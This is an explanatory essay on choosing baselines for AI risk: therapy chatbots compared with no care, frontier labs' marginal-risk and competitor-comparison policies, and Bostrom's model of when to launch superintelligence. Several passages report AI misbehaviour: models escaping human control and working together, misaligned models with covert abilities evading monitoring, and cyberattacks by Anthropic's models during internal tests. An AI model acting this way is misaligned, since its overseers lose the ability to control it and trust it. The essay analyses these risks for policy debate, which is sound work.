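Trials cannot easily measure the rate of harm. If none of 106 users suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be almost 3%. If one user in 100,000 were seriously harmed, a trial of this size would probably include no cases, but there would be 8,000 among 800 million users. The trials also tend to exclude or supervise the people most at risk, whereas anyone can use ChatGPT alone at night.

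### People who would have had help anyway

Whether a chatbot is better than nothing matters most for people who would otherwise have nothing. Let b be the average benefit of a chatbot compared with no help, t the benefit of a therapist or a good friend compared with no help, and p the share of users who give up that better help because they have the chatbot. Then:

average benefit per user = b − p × t

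If a chatbot lowers a depression score by 2 points and a therapist lowers it by 6 (both numbers are invented), users gain on average only if fewer than a third of them give up a therapist for the chatbot. With a weaker chatbot, that threshold is lower. People who use a chatbot between therapy sessions haven't given up a therapist, so they don't count towards that third, and they may gain from both.

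Nobody has a good estimate of p. Almost three-quarters of the people who received Therabot were not taking medication or having any other therapy, which is consistent with the defenders' argument but doesn't show whether they had friends to talk to. A survey of students who used Replika, by Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford, found that 90% were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. About 3% said that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, but the survey had no control group and so cannot confirm this.

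Other users clearly have access to care. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a 2026 study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents had used chatbots for their mental health. With use this common, many users must have a doctor or a close friend. Some may use a chatbot to rehearse a hard conversation with another person, and others to avoid having it. People who left Facebook spent more time with friends, so chatbots could also be displacing time with other people, but the chatbot trials have been too short to measure this well.

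The share of people with no alternative to a chatbot could also grow over time. If insurers and governments come to treat chatbots as adequate care, they will have less reason to pay for therapists.

### The baselines regulators have chosen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that claims to treat an illness. In November 2025 it asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical therapy chatbot for adults with depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the patient in the example had "consistently refused" therapy, and a doctor would prescribe the chatbot. The baseline in the example was therefore no treatment.

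The committee saw benefits for such patients, especially in rural areas, but thought waiting lists "may not be ideal" as controls. The FDA then asked about a version sold without prescription that would diagnose and treat people who had never seen a doctor about their symptoms. For that version, the committee discussed a stricter comparison, requiring trials to show that the chatbot worked as well as a device with human involvement. The stricter comparison was sensible because people in this wider group have not refused therapy and might otherwise have gone to a clinician.

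Speakers at the hearing also disagreed about the baseline. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, said unmet need was already driving people to generative AI. He wanted the FDA to keep treating "wellness" chatbots, which do not claim to treat illness, as low risk. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research charity, replied that a user can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, and that patients who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed a warning label.

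By September 2026 the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices, and Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, found no generative AI for mental health among them. In August FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices generally and asked for views on how to assess risk and evidence. It received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

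States have moved faster, and Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) names Illinois among those that have acted. Illinois's law of August 2025 forbids companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The implied baseline is a licensed therapist, even for residents who cannot get one. California regulates companion chatbots without comparing them with an alternative. Since January 2026, their operators have had to maintain procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are talking to a machine.

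The Illinois law still allows people to confide in a general chatbot that does not claim to provide therapy. Slingshot AI withdrew its app, Ash, from the state and complained that the law had banned apps like Ash but not those chatbots. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but ChatGPT may well be the most likely alternative for an Illinois resident who would have used Ash.

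## New AI models compared with models already released

A therapy chatbot can be compared with what its user would have had instead, and companies that build the most capable AI models make a similar comparison when they assess danger. Before they release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, they estimate how much it adds to the help people can already get elsewhere, which now includes help from other AI models. The earlier model may be a rival's that came out a few months before, and it usually stays in use after the new one arrives.

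### Why companies measure marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues helped bring the idea of marginal risk into AI policy with a 2024 paper on open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Some people wanted to restrict open models because chatbots could explain how to obtain dangerous viruses. Kapoor and colleagues replied that this proves little if a search engine gives the same explanation. They asked researchers to name a specific threat, establish how serious it already was and how well existing defences worked, and then measure the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models added. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to tell how large it was.

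Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their probability. To estimate the absolute risk that a model leads to a biological attack, a company would need to know how many people want to carry one out, how many of them have a laboratory, and how often they would fail at each stage. To estimate what the model adds, the company can give one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do the same task.

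Such an experiment doesn't establish how likely an attack is. If the model doubles the volunteers' success, the chance of an attack might have risen from one in a million to two in a million, or from 5% to 10%.

Marginal risk is the right measure for someone who controls only one decision. A publisher deciding whether to reprint a chemistry textbook can reasonably ask what the reprint adds to the copies already in libraries. Absolute risk matters more to a government deciding how much to spend on defences, or to several companies that could agree to stop together.

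### Four possible baselines

A claim about marginal risk means little until the company names its baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country will suffer 27 serious cyberattacks a year once a new model is out:

| Baseline | Attacks a year at the baseline | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | +17 |
| Only the AI models of 2023 | 11 | +16 |
| Today's AI, with the company's own last model as the most dangerous | 24 | +3 |
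| Today's AI, including a rival's less protected model | 26 | +1 |

All four results are correct. The +17 includes attacks that people carry out with other companies' models, so it overstates what this company causes. The +1 is the best estimate of what the release itself will change, but it doesn't show that attacks have nearly tripled since before AI.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper for a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes two kinds of baselines for measuring the risk a new model adds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews companies' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. It recommends that companies name the baseline, disclose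 more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report by an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, notes that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A company that holds itself to a 2023 standard could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards. The Forum left open how to balance these concerns.

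### How small increases add up

The main danger of a moving baseline is what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a company accepts any new model that is at most 10% riskier than the last one, and the first model carried a 1% chance of causing a disaster:

| Releases since the first model | Rise on the previous model | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.6% |
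| 10 | 10% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 6.7% |

If each new model is 10% riskier than the last, ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6, although no single step looks large. Risk grows faster when companies measure their models against each other's. If six companies each release two models a year, and each model is 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available, the risk more than triples in a year. A stricter limit on each step would not necessarily help, because companies can reach the same total by releasing twice as many models, each about 5% riskier.

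A new model can seem less worrying than an earlier, weaker one when each is compared only with the model before it. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had two unreleased successors to its Claude Mythos 5. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company called the stronger of the two a noticeable improvement, but a smaller leap than its earlier Mythos Preview, which could find severe software flaws automatically. The new model is still a larger advance over the models of 2023 than Mythos Preview was, since it builds on everything that came between.

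Companies could keep risk from creeping up by stating in advance the highest total risk they would accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

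### Comparing a model with a rival's

By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety policies for their most advanced models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors:

| Company | Comparison in its policy as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. |
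| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. |
| Google DeepMind | It might lower its security if its model was no more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | A model counted as a critical risk only if the harmful scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open models. |
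| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. Before lowering its standard, it would have to rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and announce the change. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions would prevent OpenAI's standard from becoming the lowest but would still let it drop to just above the lowest.

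A different problem with Meta's test is that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither would count as critical, because the harmful scenario could occur with either one alone.

Companies in other industries rarely compare themselves with competitors in this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules on the grounds that another airline had killed more passengers.

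Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that stricter safeguards achieve little once an equally capable model without them is available. To rely on that argument, a company has to establish three things.

A company that compares its new model with a rival's must first show that the rival's model has passed the danger threshold. This is hard even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections without knowing for certain whether the model needed them. In February 2026 it admitted that ruling out that a model had passed one of its thresholds for automated research took judgements "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). For a rival's model, the only evidence may be published test results and press releases, which can be exaggerated.

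The company must then show that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards. Rivals keep some of these secret, and an outsider cannot detect them all by chatting with the model. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Most companies appear to have no rigorous way of judging how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's.

A company can wrongly loosen its safeguards if it overrates a rival's model or underrates that model's protections. Stronger safeguards take money and time, so a company under commercial pressure has a motive to make both mistakes.

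Even with perfect information, the company must show that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. That depends on the kind of harm:

- **Deliberate misuse.** A terrorist who can already use an unprotected model may gain little from a second one. But the terrorist has to know about the first model and be able to run it, which can be difficult with an open model. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either is alone.
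- **Accidents.** Bad medical advice and encouragement of delusions harm more people when more people use a poorly protected model. A rival's carelessness does nothing to protect the company's own users.
- **Loss of control.** If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models have nearly a 2% chance, and models that escape might work together.

Comparing a company's model with a rival's makes the most sense for deliberate misuse, where the same few people might use either model. It makes little sense for accidents, unless the company's model mostly replaces a worse one from a rival.

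Williams and colleagues also warn that such comparisons let the least responsible company set the standard for everyone. A company that recognises a danger, guards against it and then removes the safeguard may, they add, struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. They offer the analogy of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner could truthfully argue that better protection at that one mine would not have prevented the cancer, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

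### When everyone else is doing it

Some critics reject this reasoning on moral grounds, even if the measurements are accurate. They imagine a virus laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If its director learned that another laboratory was equally careless, people would not accept that as a reason to carry on. The critics also think that companies ought to agree not to build systems that pose an unacceptable risk, and that talk of marginal risk distracts them from doing so.

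One might add that there are only a handful of leading developers, so each must be responsible for a large share of the total. That does not follow, as an example with three developers shows. Suppose each has an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of making it safe if it does. Whoever gets there first decides the outcome, because a safe system would prevent later dangerous ones. With n developers:

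chance of disaster = (1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to a risk of 86.4%, far less than a third of the total. This is a poor defence of the third developer, because all three are in the same position and each could claim to be the third. Together they would then take responsibility for only 8.64 percentage points of a total risk of more than 89%. The risk would hardly change if one developer quit, but it would disappear if all three did.

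The risk a new model adds also depends on how high the risk already is. If three developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be just under 3%, and the third developer would account for about a third of it. A company's claim that its model adds little risk is therefore most convincing when the total risk is very high.

The example leaves out several things that matter in practice. Developers use similar methods, so if one fails to make its system safe, the others probably will too. A third competitor may make the first two hurry, and may also make an agreement harder to reach because one more company could break it.

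The third developer might also be more careful than the others. If the newcomer in the same example has a 50% chance of making its system safe, the chance of disaster falls from 86.4% with two developers to about 76% with three. To avoid raising the risk, the newcomer needs about a 19% chance of success, nearly twice that of its rivals.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company with an argument of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that a careful company can lower the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist", partly because competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic that he uses as a baseline. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Any estimate of Anthropic's net effect has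 to count that acceleration against the benefits, and Anthropic's own employees are best placed to make it.

### Anthropic's rules for marginal risk

Anthropic has written the most detailed rules on when it may rely on comparisons with models already released. In the first version of its safety policy, published in 2023, it promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, except in an "extreme emergency". In October 2024 the company widened the exception to cover cases where another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

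Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasons that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

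The two lists differ greatly for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a system make a strong argument that no user, thief or member of its own staff could use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security good enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing the system. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, detailed logs of its own AI development and regular alignment tests, but does not guarantee that it will meet the recommended standard.

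Several rules limit how far the company can hide behind its rivals:

- It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards.
- It must say so when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models.
- If it considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to seek regulation.
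- If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can approve it themselves.

For one threshold, help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic also suggests comparing models against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, a baseline that does not change as newer models are released.

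These rules are useful because a reader can see both the total risk and the excuse for accepting it, but they have two weak points. First, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means, and so would probably decide whether marginal risk played a "major" role. Second, the definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic can't avoid the risks from a rival's model, but a government could restrict that model, and the rivals could agree to restrain themselves.

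Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors can show that their own models are safe. The promise does not cover a close race in which some competitors are careless, the situation that most worries both critics and Anthropic.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the February rewrite, Williams and Freund explain that the old policy began with strict safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if others did not match them. The new policy begins with weaker commitments, and Anthropic adds to them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but justifies a release would attract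 less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing more in return, and note that Anthropic still mostly assesses itself.

Their overall view became more favourable as they studied the policy. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and its new reports cover models that it uses internally. Their best argument is that if Anthropic had kept both its promise to pause and the old policy's exception, it would have had a strong incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small whenever a pause became expensive. They prefer a company that admits it might go ahead in a dangerous situation. That seems right as far as honesty goes, but an honest report reduces risk only if someone outside the company acts on it.

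Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives some idea of how the company applies the policy. Anthropic makes eight main claims to argue that misaligned models (models with goals their developers did not intend) are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities and that monitoring would probably catch serious problems. These are claims about absolute risk. Part of the supporting evidence is experience with Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests that hidden, severe misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. That inference gets weaker the more the new models differ from the old. According to SC Media, Anthropic also raised one of its risk ratings in the report from "very low" to "low", citing incidents that included cyberattacks by three of its models during internal tests.

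On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, so this pause is much narrower than the one in the old policy. It may still slow the creep in the baseline a little, because a generally released model becomes part of the baseline for every other company, and rivals have less of an excuse to release similar models if Anthropic keeps its own internal.

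### The European Code of Practice

The European Union has turned some of these comparisons into rules. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs can do less testing, including skipping evaluation by independent outsiders, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk.

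The conditions are fairly strict. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests. There must also be no known difference in design or safeguards that would increase the risk. The reference model must have been through the full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared.

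These conditions address many of the problems described above. A company has to know the reference model in detail, so it will nearly always use one of its own and won't need to guess about a rival's safeguards. A model that is 10% more dangerous than its reference should fail the test, and requiring a fully assessed reference makes it hard for small increases in risk to add up over many models. The weakest part is the exception for older models, which can serve as references even if they were never fully assessed, provided the company has no other reason to think their risks are unacceptable.

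The Code is more permissive about protecting models from theft. It exempts companies from its security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is one of the best uses of marginal risk, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. The open model will also remain available because nobody can recall it, whereas a rival could strengthen the safeguards on a closed model at any time.

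Williams and colleagues, one of whom helped lead the drafting of the Code, think it is less clear whether companies may also point to competitors when deciding how well to protect a model against misuse or accidents. The exemption for security also expands each time someone publishes the weights of a more capable model, because companies may then stop securing every model less capable than that one.

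## Superintelligence compared with death from ageing and disease

AI companies mostly compare a new model with other AI, but some people compare AI with death from ageing and disease. *Superintelligence* is AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet. Some researchers think it could kill everyone, and others hope it would cure most diseases and stop ageing.

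In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave a crude version of the argument in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that people would die if AI were slowed down, and that deaths it could have prevented were "a form of murder". He did not count any deaths that developing AI quickly might cause.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is more careful because it includes the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about that danger, points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe either. He responds to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

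Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will probably die within months. He prefers this analogy to some critics' comparison with Russian roulette, a game that people can survive by not playing.

### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

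Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (just over 30). He supposes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

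(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Building superintelligence would increase people's expected remaining lifespan if the chance of it killing everyone were below about 97%. This assumes that people have 40 years left without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if they survive its arrival. If superintelligence added only 20 years, survivors would have 60 years left instead of 1,400, and the limit would fall to a third.

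The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate with it, while q₀ and q₁ are weights for how good a year of life is in each case. When the death rate is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400 in the first example. These are the highest risks that pass:

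| Years left with superintelligence | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The limits in the top row are so high because 1,400 is much larger than 40. Bostrom calls 1,400 conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. He posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, and agreed in the comments that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration.

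The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment, but one commenter objected that only billionaires might. If 1% of people got it and the rest kept their 40 years, the average would be about 54 years and the limit would be 25%. The argument therefore depends on displacement, which here means how many deaths from ageing would stop.

Another commenter worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. The formula can't represent these because its quality weights have to be positive.

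Bostrom also considers people who care less about years further in the future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, an average of 1,400 years counts as about 33, and an average of 40 counts as about 18. The limit then falls from 97% to 44%. It rises to 72% if life with superintelligence would also be twice as good.

Most people would refuse to bet their life on a coin toss that could double the time they have left. Bostrom therefore adds diminishing returns, so that an extra decade is worth less to someone who already expects centuries. With his standard setting, the limit falls to about 61%. Many people would probably also refuse a coin toss between dying now and getting a little over two and a half times as much life, after discounting, but someone with these preferences would accept it.

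### How long to wait

Besides launching now or never launching, developers could in practice wait while researchers made the technology safer. Bostrom models this by assuming that 1 in 40 people dies each year before the launch and that safety work cuts the risk of disaster by a fixed percentage each year.

Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes about 5 percentage points of risk. Each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but half of the time the launch would have killed them anyway, so the delay adds only about 1.25 points to their chance of dying. Waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it and adds more to the chance of dying before the launch. The time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%, because the reduction and the addition are then both about 2 points.

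In Bostrom's model, the risk at which to launch is:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk is already below p, the best choice is to launch immediately. These are some of the results:

| Fall in risk each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from a risk of 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | 16.9 years |
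| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter who reran the model noticed the misprint.)

Very slow and very fast progress in safety both favour an early launch. If the risk hardly falls, people die during the wait for almost no gain in safety. If it falls very quickly, most of the danger is gone within a year or two. The longest waits are best when progress is slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for. Launching early can be the best choice in the model even when it is very dangerous. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the model favours launching at once, despite an even chance that everyone dies.

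Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom also divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until developers have AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), and the second is a deliberate pause before they deploy it widely. He expects safety work to go much faster at the start of the pause, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. In his examples, the risk falls at 70% a year for about the first four months, then by 25% over the next year, and more slowly after that.

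Suppose that AGI is five years away and the risk is 20% today, falling by 5% a year until then. The best pause in the model is about nine months, or about 16 months if the starting risk is 50%. If developers could build AGI sooner, the best policy in both cases, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to do so at once and then pause for about 16 months.

The advice depends on the burst of safety progress once AGI exists, and Bostrom assumes the rates rather than measuring them. It also requires developers to stop just when they have the most to gain from continuing. Bostrom thinks the least risky pause is one where the leading company uses up part of its lead, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months. He worries that a government ban could become permanent or push the work into military programmes, and that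 a pause could move development to less careful countries.

Developers can do better than a fixed launch date if they can learn how dangerous the system is. Bostrom therefore models a pause in which they test it repeatedly, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it fails. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. He notes that this works only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

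RAND's model of delay also supported introducing driverless cars early, but those cars can improve after they go on sale, whereas nobody could fix a superintelligence after it had killed everyone.

### Leaving out future generations

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now, an approach philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. He leaves future generations for later work, along with what he calls "arcane" matters, such as whether the world is a simulation or whether digital minds have moral status. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a 2003 paper that counted future people, he argued that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

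Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the comments that counting only living people settles the answer in advance. If extinction matters only because it kills people now alive, and only AI can make them nearly immortal, then obviously they should gamble almost everything on AI. Habryka added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have taken any slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also complained that Bostrom sometimes doesn't say that his conclusions depend on counting only living people, for example when Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy".

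Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made the related objection that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. Many want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and the model's life-years don't account for those wishes.

Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be part of the truth about ethics, though he does not think it is all of it, and that it is worth working out separately. He thinks concern for children conflicts with concern for elderly parents. He also argued that governments in practice put little weight on people who might live thousands of years from now, and often leave them with debts. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. Habryka's point is stronger, because a voter can care more about next year's pension than about the year 3000 and still think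 human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now living.

One commenter tested how much the results depend on this assumption by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a purely selfish population would wait 8 months, when the risk would be about 19%, and could expect to live 1,120 years. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years, when the risk would be about 6%, and could still expect to live about 1,008 years. A fairly small concern for people not yet born therefore changes the best delay in the model from months to about a decade.

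However, counting future generations does not always favour delay. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also destroy civilisation during the wait, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might help prevent such disasters.

### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom explains that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of the population expected to die. The commenter who had rerun the model pointed out that, in the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore exactly as bad as the certain death of 97% of people. So a plan to kill 97% of humanity now, about eight billion people, in order to let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would also pass the test, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, which is more than today's average of 40.

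Bostrom replied that he meant the simple model to show only that life expectancy would rise under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The later models take account of other things that matter. He also thought that killing people chosen by lottery might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same. A lottery would give some people centuries more life and others none, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

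The commenter still objected that the timing model also allows large risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date under the model still carries a 32% chance that everyone will die. The commenter added that Bostrom's gamble is worse than the lottery for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the lottery at least leaves survivors who could have children.

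Bostrom is right that most people distinguish between killing and taking a risk. Drivers put pedestrians in danger every day, and few people regard that as murder. But the distinction gets weaker as the risk grows. If a company went ahead with a launch that it knew had a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, people would be unlikely to excuse this as merely allowing technology to advance.

### Patients who have not agreed to the operation

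A heart patient who chooses surgery usually risks only their own life, whereas a launch of superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch, but doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban.

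Bostrom answered a similar objection from Kulveit by saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the odds can help whoever decides. He expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate. That is a reasonable defence of calculating the odds, but it does not give anyone the right to act on the result.

People also differ in how much they would gain from an early launch. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone, so they would lose little by waiting ten years. An 80-year-old might not live that long. Launching early therefore shifts risk from the old to the young. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and thinks people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier date. He also thinks that giving extra weight to the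 worst off would make the best date earlier.

Haggstrom doubts that people want this bargain. He guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, but he cites no survey. Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study supports his view that life is still precious in old age. But people so unwilling to give up a few weeks may also be unwilling to risk all the time they have left.

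Haggstrom calls Bostrom's decision to set future generations aside "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless policies that others base on his numbers. Kulveit predicted that people would repeat the surgery analogy and the harbour slogan without the assumptions behind them. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

### Medicine as the alternative

Doctors can delay death from ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of narrower AI that designs drugs but cannot run the world. Bostrom recognises this, but he doubts that AI just short of AGI would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. Still, he writes that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer wait for safer AI. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five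 years, they could wait 50 years at about the same risk of dying as they would face in less than ten years today.

How much this matters depends on the yearly chance of dying during the wait. The table below applies Bostrom's formula to different death rates, with a risk of disaster that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year:

| Yearly chance of dying while waiting | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
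|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's figure) | 19% | 8 months |
| 1.25% (half of that) | 10% | 6.6 years |
| 0.8% (the world's death rate today) | 6% | 11 years |
| 0.25% (a tenth of Bostrom's figure) | 1.7% | 24 years |

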